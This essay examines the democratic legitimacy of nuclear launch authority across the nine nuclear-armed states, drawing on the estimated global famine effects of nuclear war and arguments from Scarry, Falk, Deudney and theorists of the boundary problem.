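# Democratic Legitimacy and the Few Who Decide to Risk Nuclear Catastrophe

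## Who can order a nuclear strike, who would suffer it, and what makes power legitimate

The president of the United States may order a nuclear strike even if every adviser objects. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the president need not consult anyone first, including Congress. Once the order has gone out, no official, legislator or judge can lawfully stop it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). Eight other states have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In each of them, one leader or a small group holds the power to use the weapons, and the plans for using them are largely secret.

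Critics regard this as rule without consent, because the people whom a nuclear war would kill have not agreed to let anyone start it. Defenders reply that a country can deter a nuclear attack only if someone can retaliate immediately, using secret plans. The dispute is about who, if anyone, is entitled to order a nuclear strike. Whether nuclear weapons keep the peace and whether threatening to use them is moral are separate questions, and people who agree about entitlement may well disagree about both. In recent years, a similar dispute has arisen about the leaders of a few artificial intelligence companies, some of whom say that the technology they are building might cause a global catastrophe.

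### The order and the people who carry it out

Launch authority is the legal power to order the use of nuclear weapons. A person who can exercise it without anyone else's agreement has sole authority. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle traces the written US policy from a 1948 National Security Council paper to a 2024 Defense Department report that reaffirmed it. She also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said the arrangement made them somewhat or very uncomfortable.

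The president's military advisers may offer counsel, but they must then transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, would in most cases help to plan any operation that might involve nuclear weapons, but *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) finds that neither has a veto. The one legal limit is that the duty to obey covers only lawful orders, and commanders might try to adjust an order to comply with the laws of armed conflict. The Congressional Research Service finds no other legal barrier, even to a strike before any nuclear attack on the United States or its allies.

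Lewis and Tertrais reconstruct the US launch procedure from official documents and the accounts of former officials. A military aide stays near the president with a satchel, the "football", which holds a book of strike options. The president picks one and calls the Pentagon's command centre, where an officer issues a challenge code and the president gives the matching reply. Staff turn the choice into a message of about 150 characters, including the codes that unlock the weapons, and send it to the crews. Launching a land-based missile normally requires four people in two separate capsules to turn their keys together, so a president cannot physically fire a missile alone. But the codes establish only that the order came from the president, and nobody in the chain has the job of asking whether it is a good idea. One captain of an American missile submarine has indicated that he would want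 confirmation and a justification before launching in peacetime, and the navy reportedly expects captains to make contact if an order arrives unexpectedly. Such a query might delay a strike, but it would not give anyone the right to forbid it.

First use means using nuclear weapons before an opponent has used them. Retaliation, or a second strike, is a nuclear response to a nuclear attack. The American president's sole authority to order a strike covers both, although the usual case for it concerns retaliation, when a president might have only minutes to decide. That case starts from deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. A threat deters only to the extent that it is credible, meaning that the opponent believes someone would carry it out.

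This creates what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the proper person orders their use and never otherwise, and a measure that serves one aim can harm the other. Requiring two people to act together makes a rogue launch less likely but adds a point at which a genuine order could fail. Under predelegation, leaders give subordinates advance permission to use the weapons if nobody can reach the leadership. This makes retaliation more certain but puts the decision in more hands. American commanders held such permission from 1957 to 1968.

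### Nine arrangements

Few studies compare all nine nuclear-armed states. The table follows Lewis and Tertrais (2019) and includes later changes in Pakistan and North Korea.

| State | Who holds launch authority | What remains secret or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, alone | Whether an order would pass through the defence secretary; whether any predelegation survives |
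| Russia | The president, who prepares the authorisation with the defence minister and the chief of the general staff | Whether either of the other two could block it |
| Britain | The prime minister | Who the prime minister's nuclear deputies are |
| France | The president | The emergency line of succession |
| China | The Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping | Whether anyone but Xi has a real say; who would act if he could not |
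| India | A council of ministers, in which the prime minister has the final word | Who would act in the prime minister's place |
| Pakistan | By a 2010 law, an authority of civilian and military leaders | Whether that body still decides, after changes in 2025 |
| Israel | The prime minister, with at least one other person, probably the defence minister | Nearly everything, since Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal |
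| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Whether and when he would delegate the power |

The person or body that formally holds the power to order a nuclear strike may not be the one that would decide. India's 2017 doctrine describes a council as the only body that can take nuclear decisions, but reserves the ultimate decision for the prime minister. In China the commission formally gives the order, but Xi was its only civilian member in 2019, and Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the choice would probably be his alone. Israel's practice of involving a second minister is a weaker check when the prime minister is also minister of defence, as has often been the case.

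Specialists disagree about whether the Russian president alone can order a nuclear strike. Born (2007), in *National Governance of Nuclear Weapons*, states that the president lacks sole authority because he, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff jointly control the release codes. Lewis and Tertrais group Russia with the United States and France as countries where one elected person clearly holds political authority, but they list the exact roles of the other two officials as an open question. Much of the published detail about the codes describes the Soviet system or the years just after it, and nobody can settle the question without access to current procedures.

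Pakistan's arrangements have changed most. Under the older rules, the prime minister chaired a body that sought consensus and could decide by majority vote if it failed to reach one. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), a constitutional amendment that year gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, full command of the division that manages the stockpile. The officer who now oversees the nuclear command reports through the army's chain of command, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. However, managing the stockpile is not the same as authorising its use, and it is unclear whether the body would still vote.

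Since 2026, Article 89 of North Korea's constitution has assigned command of the nuclear forces to Kim Jong Un as chairman of the State Affairs Commission and allowed him to delegate their use to a nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats delegation as a new development. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) finds it in a 2022 law and suggests that the constitution merely publicises existing plans for responding to a strike on the leadership. The earlier law makes 38 North's reading more likely.

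### Who is exposed

Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the targets. If the climate models are right, a large war would kill many more people later and farther away. Burning cities give off soot, and an intense enough fire can lift it into the stratosphere, where it stays for years, spreads around the globe and dims the sun. The land cools, rainfall declines and harvests fail.

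Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled how soot from a nuclear war would affect the food supply. They combined climate simulations with models of major crops and the wild fish catch for six war scenarios, which produce between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. Cutting food waste, one of the remedies they examined, would add little to the calories available.

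CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* sets out several of the assumptions behind these figures in its account of the study. The largest war lasts a week, involves 4,400 weapons and kills 360 million people directly. International trade stops, so a country that imports its grain goes hungry even if another has some to spare. The study counts famine deaths after two years and assumes that everyone else receives the minimum needed to survive. Under the same assumptions, a much smaller war causes 255 million famine deaths.

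Many of the victims would live outside the countries at war. The United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million inhabitants, so even if all of them died, about nine in ten of the 5 billion dead would be from other countries. India and Pakistan have about 1.7 billion between them, so a toll above 2 billion would include at least 300 million people from elsewhere.

Other modellers, led by Reisner, predict that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of threats to human survival, records this disagreement without resolving it. Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee traced the chain of causes from detonation to famine and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step.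 Among the most uncertain steps are the fires, because nobody knows well how much burnable material a modern city holds, and the behaviour of people and markets afterwards. The committee ran no models, gave no death toll of its own and did not consider radioactive fallout. It also judged that a state would more probably use about half its arsenal than all of it, and proposed a baseline of 2,000 warheads for a large war, less than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' largest case.

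The figure of 5 billion therefore best describes the result of a very large war under harsh assumptions. The number of people who would die in neutral countries is very uncertain. It is much more certain that many people there would suffer, because they would lose trade, finance and supplies even if little soot reached them. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a record of a meeting held by an international network of scientists, emphasizes these "cascading" effects and adds that damage to fish stocks would limit how far the sea could make up for lost harvests.

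A fuller assessment is due in 2027 from a scientific panel of 21 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in December 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, says 144 states, including China, backed the inquiry. Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

### Legitimacy and consent

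Democratic legitimacy is the right to make binding or dangerous decisions for other people because those people authorise and can control whoever decides. It does not depend on whether the decisions are wise. If a neighbour gets into your bank account and moves your savings into a fund that doubles in value, the investment is excellent, but the neighbour had no right to make it. An elected council is entitled to decide how to spend public money, even if it chooses badly and builds a stadium nobody uses. The political scientist Sterre van Buuren takes a similar procedural view of democracy in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), which asks whether voters can control a decision, whatever ends it serves. Some thinkers separate legitimacy from wisdom less sharply and hold that superior knowledge and virtue can themselves give someone the right to rule, a position the political theorist Robert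 Dahl called guardianship.

Three tests make the procedural view more concrete. Prior authorisation means the people exposed to a decision, or representatives they chose, agreed beforehand to the power and its limits. Continuing control means they can alter, halt or withdraw the power while someone is using it. Accountability afterwards means they can learn what the decision-makers did, judge it, and remove or punish those responsible. A central bank that raises interest rates can usually satisfy all three. Parliament passed the statute that gave the bank its power, legislators can summon the governor or amend the statute, and the bank publishes its minutes in time for the government to consider them when deciding whether to reappoint the governor.

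The tests are based on democratic theory. Van Buuren draws on Josiah Ober, who argues that citizens can delegate power democratically as long as they can choose between distinct candidates, remove the winners, and know enough to judge them. Philip Pettit adds that citizens need ways to contest decisions between elections, such as courts, public inquiries and ombudsmen, or they would lose control until the next vote.

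An arrangement can do well on one test of legitimacy and badly on another. British voters choose the parliament from which a prime minister emerges, but the prime minister may name up to three nuclear deputies in secret, so voters cannot have approved them by name. Lewis and Tertrais raise a similar doubt about the American line of succession, which passes to unelected cabinet secretaries after the first three offices. In Pakistan, a simple majority of parliament can remove the prime minister, but removing the army chief from his new post takes two thirds. As a five-star officer, he also has lifelong immunity from prosecution. North Korea's assembly still formally elects Kim, but 38 North reports that it can no longer dismiss him. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, as the all-affected principle holds, an election in one country cannot authorise a risk to people in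 other countries.

Prior authorisation depends on consent, and people use that word for different things. A patient who signs a form before a knee operation gives express consent. A diner who orders from a menu gives tacit consent to pay, without saying so. A paramedic who treats an unconscious cyclist relies on hypothetical consent, assuming the cyclist would have agreed if asked.

Each kind of consent has its limits. The patient's signature does not entitle the surgeon to operate on the hip as well. The diner's order counts as agreement because everyone knows what ordering in a restaurant means and because the diner could have walked out. Consent is much harder to infer when people do not know what their conduct signifies or have no bearable way to refuse. The cyclist has not agreed to anything. The paramedic has a good reason to act while asking is impossible, but loses it once the cyclist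 wakes and says no. These limits apply in turn to the arguments that citizens consent to nuclear weapons by voting, by staying in the country and paying taxes, or because any sensible person would want the protection.

### Owning, planning and launching

It also has to specify what they consent to. A nuclear-armed state decides to own an arsenal, plans how to use it, and may one day decide to launch. In the United States, different people make these decisions. Congress controls the money, which gives it real power over what the country owns. Born records that it refused for a third year running to fund a new type of warhead the administration wanted. The president approves targeting policy, sets the alert rate of the forces and authorises the release of weapons, and Congress has no power over the order to fire.

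Van Buuren accepts that legislatures constantly reaffirm consent to keeping a nuclear arsenal when they approve defence budgets, but denies that this amounts to consent to any particular use of it. Similarly, a town that votes money for police firearms has not agreed to a particular shooting. It has perhaps agreed to a policy on when officers may shoot, if it has seen one. The nuclear equivalent of that policy is the war plan. Debate tends to overlook the decision to adopt a plan, although it shapes the decision to strike, because a president with little time chooses among the options in the nuclear football, which planners drafted long before.

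In Britain, planning a nuclear strike and ordering it can be nearly the same act. Since 1972, each prime minister has written a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. Officials have in the past offered prime ministers options that include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Voters do not learn which option the prime minister chose. A commander would act on the letter only after the government had been destroyed, when the prime minister would probably be dead and unable to answer to any parliament or court.

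## The argument that citizens have not consented

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, has made the best-known case that nuclear weapons and government by consent cannot coexist. She set out her core legal argument in a law review article, *War and the Social Contract* (1991), and expanded it into a book, *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she says that Americans could have got rid of either the weapons or "Congress and the citizens", and did the latter. She means "monarchy" literally. Rain Taxi's review of *Thermonuclear Monarchy* quotes her as applying the word to the form of government that results when a country dismantles its just distribution of authority and risk. Critics now use "nuclear monarchy" for the concentration of launch authority in one person.

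### A weapon that needs almost nobody

In a war fought with rifles, it takes many people to kill many people. Scarry calls a weapon "out of ratio" if it lets very few people kill very many. Her favourite illustration is Richard Nixon's remark to reporters, while he was facing impeachment, that he could go into his office, pick up the telephone, and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. She argues that the population has no part in authorising an attack with such a weapon, even though very many of them would suffer it.

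The US Constitution, on her reading, puts two obstacles in the way of a war. The more familiar one is that Article I gives Congress the power to declare war. The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 considered leaving the decision to the president, or to the Senate alone, which would have been quicker, but they chose both houses. George Mason, a delegate from Virginia, said he was for "clogging rather than facilitating war". The delegates made the process slow on purpose, so that a case for war would have to persuade hundreds of people who could challenge it in open debate.

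The other obstacle is the population. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, asked what could force people to obey the law if they did not recognise a duty to do so. An army might, but Hobbes then asked, "what shall force the army?" A leader who wants a war must persuade people to carry the guns. Scarry argues that the Second Amendment, the right to bear arms, protects this obstacle in law. The founders feared a standing army loyal to the executive, so they spread military power through a militia of ordinary citizens. She argues that a country should spread authority over its power to injure as widely as it can, however great that power is, though she does not want everyone to own a gun.

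She compares going to war with amending the Constitution. Congress proposes an amendment, but the states must ratify it. Similarly, Congress declares a war, and the population ratifies it by turning up to fight. When she wrote, members of Congress had proposed more than 5,000 amendments in two centuries and only 26 had survived both stages. She suspects that a similar proportion of the wars leaders imagine would survive if they had to pass both stages too.

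The president can order a nuclear strike without a vote in Congress, and a few crews can carry it out. Scarry therefore sees in a missile everything the founders dreaded in a standing army, because it is permanently ready, the executive controls it, and it does not depend on the population for anything. She concludes that nuclear weapons break the social contract, the agreement by which people are supposed to accept a government in return for protection from violence. John Locke distinguished societies that rest on such an agreement from those that rest on force of arms. Scarry argues that if one person can expose everyone to death without anyone's agreement, a society based on agreement has begun to turn into one based on force.

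Adding a few more officers to the launch procedure would not satisfy her, because she regards the difference between two people and twenty as irrelevant. She compares these numbers with the 535 members of Congress and with the roughly 3% of the population who fought in the wars of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a share that would have meant more than seven million Americans in 1991. She also distinguishes authorisation from justification. A war can be unjust even if the population has authorised it, but in a society founded on agreement, no government can justify a war without that authorisation.

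### How people refuse to fight

Scarry's historical evidence concerns people who refused consent, some of them before they had joined the military. Towards the end of the War of 1812, the US secretary of war proposed conscription, but strong opposition kept the proposal from going any further. Abraham Lincoln's draft set off riots in New York in 1863. During the Vietnam War, according to the legal scholar Alexander Bickel, the antiwar movement brought down a sitting president in 1968 before anyone had cast a vote in a national election.

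Others refused once the war had begun. Desertions from the French army rose from 509 in 1914 to 21,174 in 1917, when mutinies broke out in sixteen army corps and some trenches were barely guarded. Nearly 250,000 white men in the Confederacy are thought to have deserted or avoided conscription during the American Civil War. In 1919, British soldiers who wanted to go home went on strike in camps across the country. Winston Churchill, who hoped to send troops against the Bolsheviks in Russia, admitted to the prime minister that "our orders would not be obeyed".

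Citizens could not stop a nuclear war by refusing conscription, striking or protesting, because it would require no conscripts or factory workers and would be over long before a march could form. Van Buuren adds that each side might fire again within minutes, so citizens would have no time between rounds to withdraw their support. The missile crews could still refuse, but they are a small group whom the armed forces select and train to carry out the order. Their refusal would be a matter of individual conscience and would not show what the population wanted.

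The contrast is real, although Scarry makes conventional war sound more consensual than it was. Desertion and mutiny were serious crimes, and a conscript who stayed in the trench because he feared a court martial had not consented in the way a patient consents to a knee operation. The mutinies show that governments depended on the cooperation of large numbers of people and could lose it. This dependence was a check on power, even if few of those people were free to choose.

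The check has also weakened for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Business Standard's *Absolute power*, a review of Scarry's book that first ran in the New York Times, objects that the United States ended conscription after Vietnam and that a professional army answers to its commander-in-chief, not to the people. Scarry wants to bring back the draft. But a nuclear war needs only a handful of people, whereas even a highly automated conventional war needs thousands, as van Buuren points out in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*.

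### The trouble with the constitutional argument

Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment is the weakest part of her case. *Bomb Control*, an otherwise admiring review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, finds it unconvincing because the founders were thinking of rifles that a man could carry and cannon that he could roll. Scarry conceded in 1991 that only four Supreme Court rulings had centred on the amendment and that they were muddled, and she called for a new interpretation. The court gave one in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), but contrary to her reading, it held that the amendment protects an individual's right to keep a gun for self-defence, whether or not that person serves in a militia. It is hard to derive a public right of control over missiles from that ruling.

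Her argument from Article I is stronger, and several legal scholars have made it independently, but it has had little success in practice. Two congressmen sued in 1987 to challenge the president's power to order first use, and a federal judge in California ruled that their claim was not yet ripe for decision. A court that waits until a president is about to order a strike would probably have no time to hear the case.

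Congress has not guarded its power to declare war closely either. By Scarry's count, it has formally declared only five wars, the last being the Second World War. Korea and Vietnam were undeclared, and Scarry accepts in *North Korea’s new law is far from the only nuclear threat* (2022) that the requirement for a declaration "does not provide much of a check". She thinks that having nuclear weapons encouraged presidents to bypass Congress in conventional wars too. That may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the Civil War, which predates nuclear weapons, is not among the five either. Business Standard's reviewer says that Congress gave away most of its war-making power long ago. If so, the president's launch authority is an extreme case of a wider failure to guard that power.

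An argument about the American founders also cannot be applied to every nuclear state. Scarry notes that France and India have similar rules on declaring war, and that Russia's president needs the agreement of the upper house of parliament for military action abroad. North Korea's constitution, however, authorises its leader to declare war. Kim Jong Un holds that power constitutionally, yet nobody would infer that North Koreans had agreed to it. Any objection to his position must therefore rest on something other than a breach of the constitution.

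### Permanent emergency and nuclear despotism

Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the End of Democracy* that the existence of nuclear weapons damages democracy, even if nobody ever fires one. His objection does not depend on any particular constitution. Van Buuren draws on Falk's work to explain why the damage occurs. During a flood or an invasion, a government may take exceptional powers and give them back afterwards. But a nuclear war could begin on any day, so the emergency never ends and the leader keeps the powers for good.

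Scarry objects that the president has bypassed Congress and the population, whereas Falk worries about how long the powers last. By his reasoning, it would be dangerous to grant such powers if they never lapsed, even if a legislature had properly voted for them. His concern is relevant to *Bomb Control*'s complaint that Scarry overlooks the Roman Republic, whose constitution allowed for a dictator in emergencies. The Roman dictator was supposed to step down within six months, but a president's launch authority passes to the next president without a break.

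Falk also worries that governments will treat dissent as a threat, because an enemy who sees a divided public may doubt that the leader would retaliate. Van Buuren finds that no nuclear-armed democracy has formally restricted free speech to protect deterrence. Israel censors discussion of its arsenal, but does so because it denies having one.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney calls the same concentration of power nuclear despotism. Doyle (2013), in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, quotes his three reasons for calling nuclear weapons inherently despotic. Decisions about their use must be fast, one individual makes them, and the people affected cannot have their interests represented at that moment. Deudney says this despotism exists in every nuclear-armed state, whatever its constitution, because it results from the speed of the missiles. He adds that leaving the decision to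 one person makes nuclear war more likely, because that person can be mistaken or corrupt.

Deudney and Scarry disagree about how far the damage spreads to the rest of government. Scarry says a country with a monarch for nuclear war cannot keep a better form of government for everything else. She blames the decline of Congress on its loss of control over war, and expects it to recover its stature if it regains that control. Deudney accepts that elections, courts and legislatures still restrain the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Doyle says one reason is that deterrence has not required governments to mobilise whole societies, as the industrial wars of the twentieth century did.

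The evidence favours Deudney. Nixon was about to lose the presidency when he made his remark about the telephone, and the power to kill 70 million people did not help him keep it. Deudney does expect the threat of nuclear terrorism to push governments towards more surveillance and fewer civil liberties, but that danger comes from nuclear material escaping government control and would exist even if ten people had to agree to every launch.

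### Three ways to control a decision

Van Buuren asks more exactly what citizens would need to control nuclear weapons. She distinguishes three modes of democratic control. In the representative mode, people choose their leaders and can remove them. In the pluralist mode, they act through organisations such as parties, unions and campaign groups, which lobby, protest or take part in official consultations. In the participatory mode, they make decisions themselves, for instance in a referendum or a citizens' assembly. If a city plans to build a motorway through a park, residents might vote out the mayor, join a group that fights the plan at a public inquiry, or force a referendum. A policy is democratic if at least one of these modes gives people real power over it.

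She argues that the pluralist and participatory modes no longer operate when a leader is deciding whether to launch. At most a handful of officials take part, and no other branch of government or outside group is involved. The representative mode remains in a weak form if voters elected the leader, although candidates who want to deter an enemy have reason to hide what they would do.

That leaves accountability afterwards. Van Buuren's most original argument is that a decision to use nuclear weapons could destroy the means of holding anyone responsible for it. Voters can respond to most bad decisions. A parliament that has approved a disastrous war can vote to end it, and even countries whose democracies ended in defeat and occupation have become democracies again after the occupiers left. But a nuclear strike on another nuclear-armed state is likely to provoke a nuclear response, which could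 kill the leaders who ordered the strike, most of the voters who might have punished them, and the judges who might have tried them. Any survivors might struggle to establish who fired first, particularly if one side had launched on warning of an attack and the warning was false.

She distinguishes this problem from those that governments could choose to reduce. A state willing to retaliate more slowly could consult more people, and a state that relied less on bluff could be more open with its voters. But such reforms would not slow down a missile or allow a political system to survive a nuclear war. She therefore concludes that nuclear weapons can be made more democratic, but never democratic enough.

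Her argument applies best to first use against a nuclear-armed opponent. If the victim cannot hit back, the attacker's institutions stay intact. After Harry Truman ordered the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, American voters could still vote him out in 1948. When a leader retaliates against a real attack, that attack may already have destroyed the courts and the electorate, so the leader is not solely to blame for their absence. A leader who retaliates against an attack that never happened has used nuclear weapons first by mistake, and so bears much more of the blame.

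Citizens may have consented to a nuclear launch beforehand even if they can't hold anyone accountable afterwards. Scarry distinguishes consent that people give once, at the start, from consent that they must keep giving and can withdraw. Volunteers in medical research can leave a trial at any time. A patient under anaesthetic can't change her mind during an operation, yet we don't usually say that the surgeon is operating without her consent. But somebody told her what the operation was, she could have refused it, and she expects to wake up. If citizens have given similar consent to a nuclear launch, they must have done so clearly and in advance. Elections and budgets are the obvious places to look for it.

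### Does a vote for a president approve a launch?

Americans elect their president, and the president's power to order a nuclear strike is public knowledge. On one view, people who vote for a candidate consent to the powers that come with the office, just as they accept that the winner will appoint judges they have never heard of. Democracies delegate many grave decisions without asking voters about each one.

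Defenders of the president's power sometimes say that the president speaks for the whole country while a member of Congress speaks only for a district or a state. Part of Scarry's answer is that this would matter only if the choice were between the president and one member. The whole country elects Congress too, and Congress contains far more people. This is a good reason to think that the president has no better claim than Congress to start a war, but it does not show that voters have withheld the power from the president.

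A more serious problem is that many voters did not know the policy. In 1984 a poll by the Public Agenda Foundation found that 81% of Americans were unaware that their country's policy allowed first use, and thought it had nuclear weapons only to defend itself. Harvard Magazine reports a 2004 poll in which most people thought the United States had about 200 nuclear weapons, when it had thousands. Both polls are old, and people may have learned more since then from a well-publicised argument about a particular president. But a voter who believed in 1984 that the president could only retaliate did not consent to first use by voting for him.

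Better-informed voters would still have had little choice, because every serious candidate would take office with the same authority. A candidate can still offer a choice about how to use it, as Jesse Jackson did during his 1988 presidential campaign when he promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The Los Angeles Times gave the promise a headline, but it never became an issue in the election. Even if it had, a voter who agreed with Jackson about nuclear weapons might have disagreed with him about taxes, and one vote has to cover everything a president might do in four years.

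An election authorises an American president to hold office, which gives the president an important claim to legitimacy that Kim Jong Un lacks. But it is poor evidence that voters have approved a nuclear launch, especially one in circumstances that nobody has described to them.

### Does a budget?

Budgets give the defenders a better argument. Legislators vote for the money year after year, so their approval is recent, and they can withdraw it. James Madison, who helped draft the Constitution, reasoned similarly. He thought it absurd that a president could build up a dangerous army, since the people would have to "silently and patiently behold the gathering storm" and keep supplying the materials. Scarry quotes this passage to show how far the country has strayed from what its founders thought possible. But the passage can also count against her, because Madison assumed that people who disliked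 what their government was building would stop paying for it, and Americans have paid for nuclear weapons for eight decades.

Citizens have also had some power to object. Kennette Benedict, a former executive director of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, believes secrecy has pushed citizens out of nuclear policy, but she also records what they achieved. In the 1950s doctors found radioactive strontium from weapons tests in babies' teeth. Women Strike for Peace, a network of about 50,000 women, and other campaigners protested against the tests, and in 1963 a treaty limited them. In June 1982 almost a million people gathered in New York to demand that both superpowers freeze their arsenals. Surveys found that 71% of Americans agreed with them, and the following May the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

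These campaigns are good examples of pluralist control, and they make it hard to argue that citizens have no say in nuclear policy. But they dealt with testing, building and deploying weapons, and none changed who could order a launch.

Support for the budget has the same limit, because it does not show how supporters want the weapons to be used, if at all. A submarine costs the same whether the president intends to fire its missiles first, only in retaliation, or never. Legislators who want a deterrent but would be horrified by a first strike vote for the same money as colleagues who would support one. Some voters may want the weapons only to exist, in the hope that an enemy will be too frightened to attack.

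Still, legislators who fund nuclear weapons should not disclaim all responsibility for their use, because anyone who knowingly funds an arsenal accepts some risk that someone will use it. When budgets are regular and openly debated, defenders can reasonably claim that citizens have consented through their representatives to the risk of keeping a deterrent, though not to a launch. The claim is weaker where governments hide or understate the cost, as the United States did for decades.

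The gap in consent is widest for the first use of nuclear weapons. In 2017 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have required the president to get permission from Congress before using nuclear weapons, except in retaliation for a nuclear attack. Two years later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith proposed a law against first use. Neither bill passed. A defender of the president's authority can say that Congress had the chance to take this power away and chose not to. That is a kind of tacit consent, but Congress can give it without a vote, and no member has to tell voters when a president may start a nuclear war.

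## The argument that other nations have no say

Suppose Congress had passed both bills, and Americans had then debated the war plan in public and approved it in a referendum. Scarry would have much less to object to. But a Brazilian farmer whose crops failed after an American strike on Russia would have had no vote, and neither would any Russian. Van Buuren therefore argues that even a perfectly democratic state could not control nuclear weapons democratically. Its voters would decide how many weapons to have, where to keep them and what would justify firing them, although people everywhere would bear the consequences. She compares the result to an oligarchy.

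It would be a large oligarchy, because the nine nuclear-armed states contain nearly half the world's population. But nobody has a vote in all nine. An Indian has no say over Pakistan's weapons, and India, the most populous of the nine, has less than a fifth of the world's people.

### Who belongs to "the people"?

If democracy is rule by the people, someone has to decide who the people are. A vote cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) examines the two answers that matter most here.

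The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin, who defended it at length in 2007, noticed that it risks being circular. If a town is choosing between two sites for a waste dump, its choice determines which families will live with the smell, so the town cannot wait for the result before deciding which families may vote. Goodin concluded that the electorate must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world.

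The chain of possible effects on people in other countries is long and weak for most policies, but it is short for nuclear war, since fallout and famine could reach countries far from the fighting. How many people would starve in those countries is very uncertain, but Goodin's version of the principle counts possible harm, so the uncertainty does not exclude anyone from having a say.

The all-subjected principle is narrower, and gives a say to everyone coerced by a power. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, used it to argue that states owe foreigners a say in immigration policy. He starts from the idea that people should be able to run their own lives. Coercion always interferes with this because it subjects one person to another's will, even if it leaves that person with good options, as an indulgent master might leave a slave. Threats count as coercion too, since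 they are meant to stop people from choosing what they otherwise might.

Anyone who coerces people therefore owes them a justification. According to Abizadeh, a liberal may accept a policy that takes everybody's interests into account and could in principle be justified to them, but a democrat also requires that they can take part in the decision. An enlightened autocrat could make perfectly just laws and still fail this democratic test. Because a border guard can turn back foreigners as well as citizens, Abizadeh concludes that the people to whom a democracy must answer are "in principle unbounded".

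Van Buuren applies this reasoning to deterrence, which restrains a government by threatening to kill its population. The threats also cover more than nuclear attacks. The United States has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against countries that break their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states have renounced such weapons. She says this gives the United States power over other countries' choices about nuclear energy. Citizens of a dictatorship have little influence over their government, but she does not think this makes the threat less coercive. A teenager caught shoplifting may fear both the police and his parents, and each still has power over him.

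Most of the people a nuclear strike would kill have attacked nobody. This weakens the argument that a state need not consult the people it deters, just as a shopkeeper need not consult burglars about an alarm. Threatening these people is more like threatening the burglar's children. A state that aimed only at remote military bases could better justify itself to the people it threatened, though not to anyone in the path of the fallout.

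*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues against Abizadeh that coercion needs democratic approval only from people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. That may weaken the case for consulting would-be migrants, some of whom can go home. It does not help defenders of nuclear deterrence, because people in Moscow or Delhi cannot opt out of being targets and the threat is indefinite.

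Much depends on what it means to be subject to a power. Goodin's 2016 discussion of the all-subjected principle concerns people bound by coercively imposed laws. An American nuclear threat does not place Russians under American law, so on that reading they have no claim. Abizadeh's broader account of coercion includes them, but it does not clearly cover the Brazilian farmer, whom nobody is trying to deter from anything. It is more accurate to say that nuclear threats coerce some foreigners and endanger the rest than to say, as Van Buuren does, that they coerce all of humanity. Bystanders' claim to a say must therefore rest on the all-affected principle. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about voting in general, and argues that the narrower principle works best as part of the wider one.

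### Allies under the umbrella

A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally with its weapons. Allied governments ought to have a better chance of a say than anyone else abroad, since they help with the planning and may suffer the retaliation. Britain once had a veto. In August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed in Quebec that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In July 1945, Britain consented to the bombing of Japan.

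Congress knew nothing of the Quebec Agreement when it passed a law in 1946 that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets, which ended the partnership in practice. Senior senators learned of Britain's veto the following year and were appalled that a foreign government could block an American decision. Britain formally gave it up in January 1948. The senators had found out about a secret agreement and insisted on changing it, as critics of nuclear monarchy want legislators to do. But the change removed the only foreign check on the president, which shows that more democracy at home can leave other nations with less of a say.

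In November 1950, with American forces retreating in Korea, Harry Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb was under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask Truman to promise to consult Britain. Truman privately assured him that he would, but his advisers insisted that he withdraw the assurance. In the public statement, Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed.

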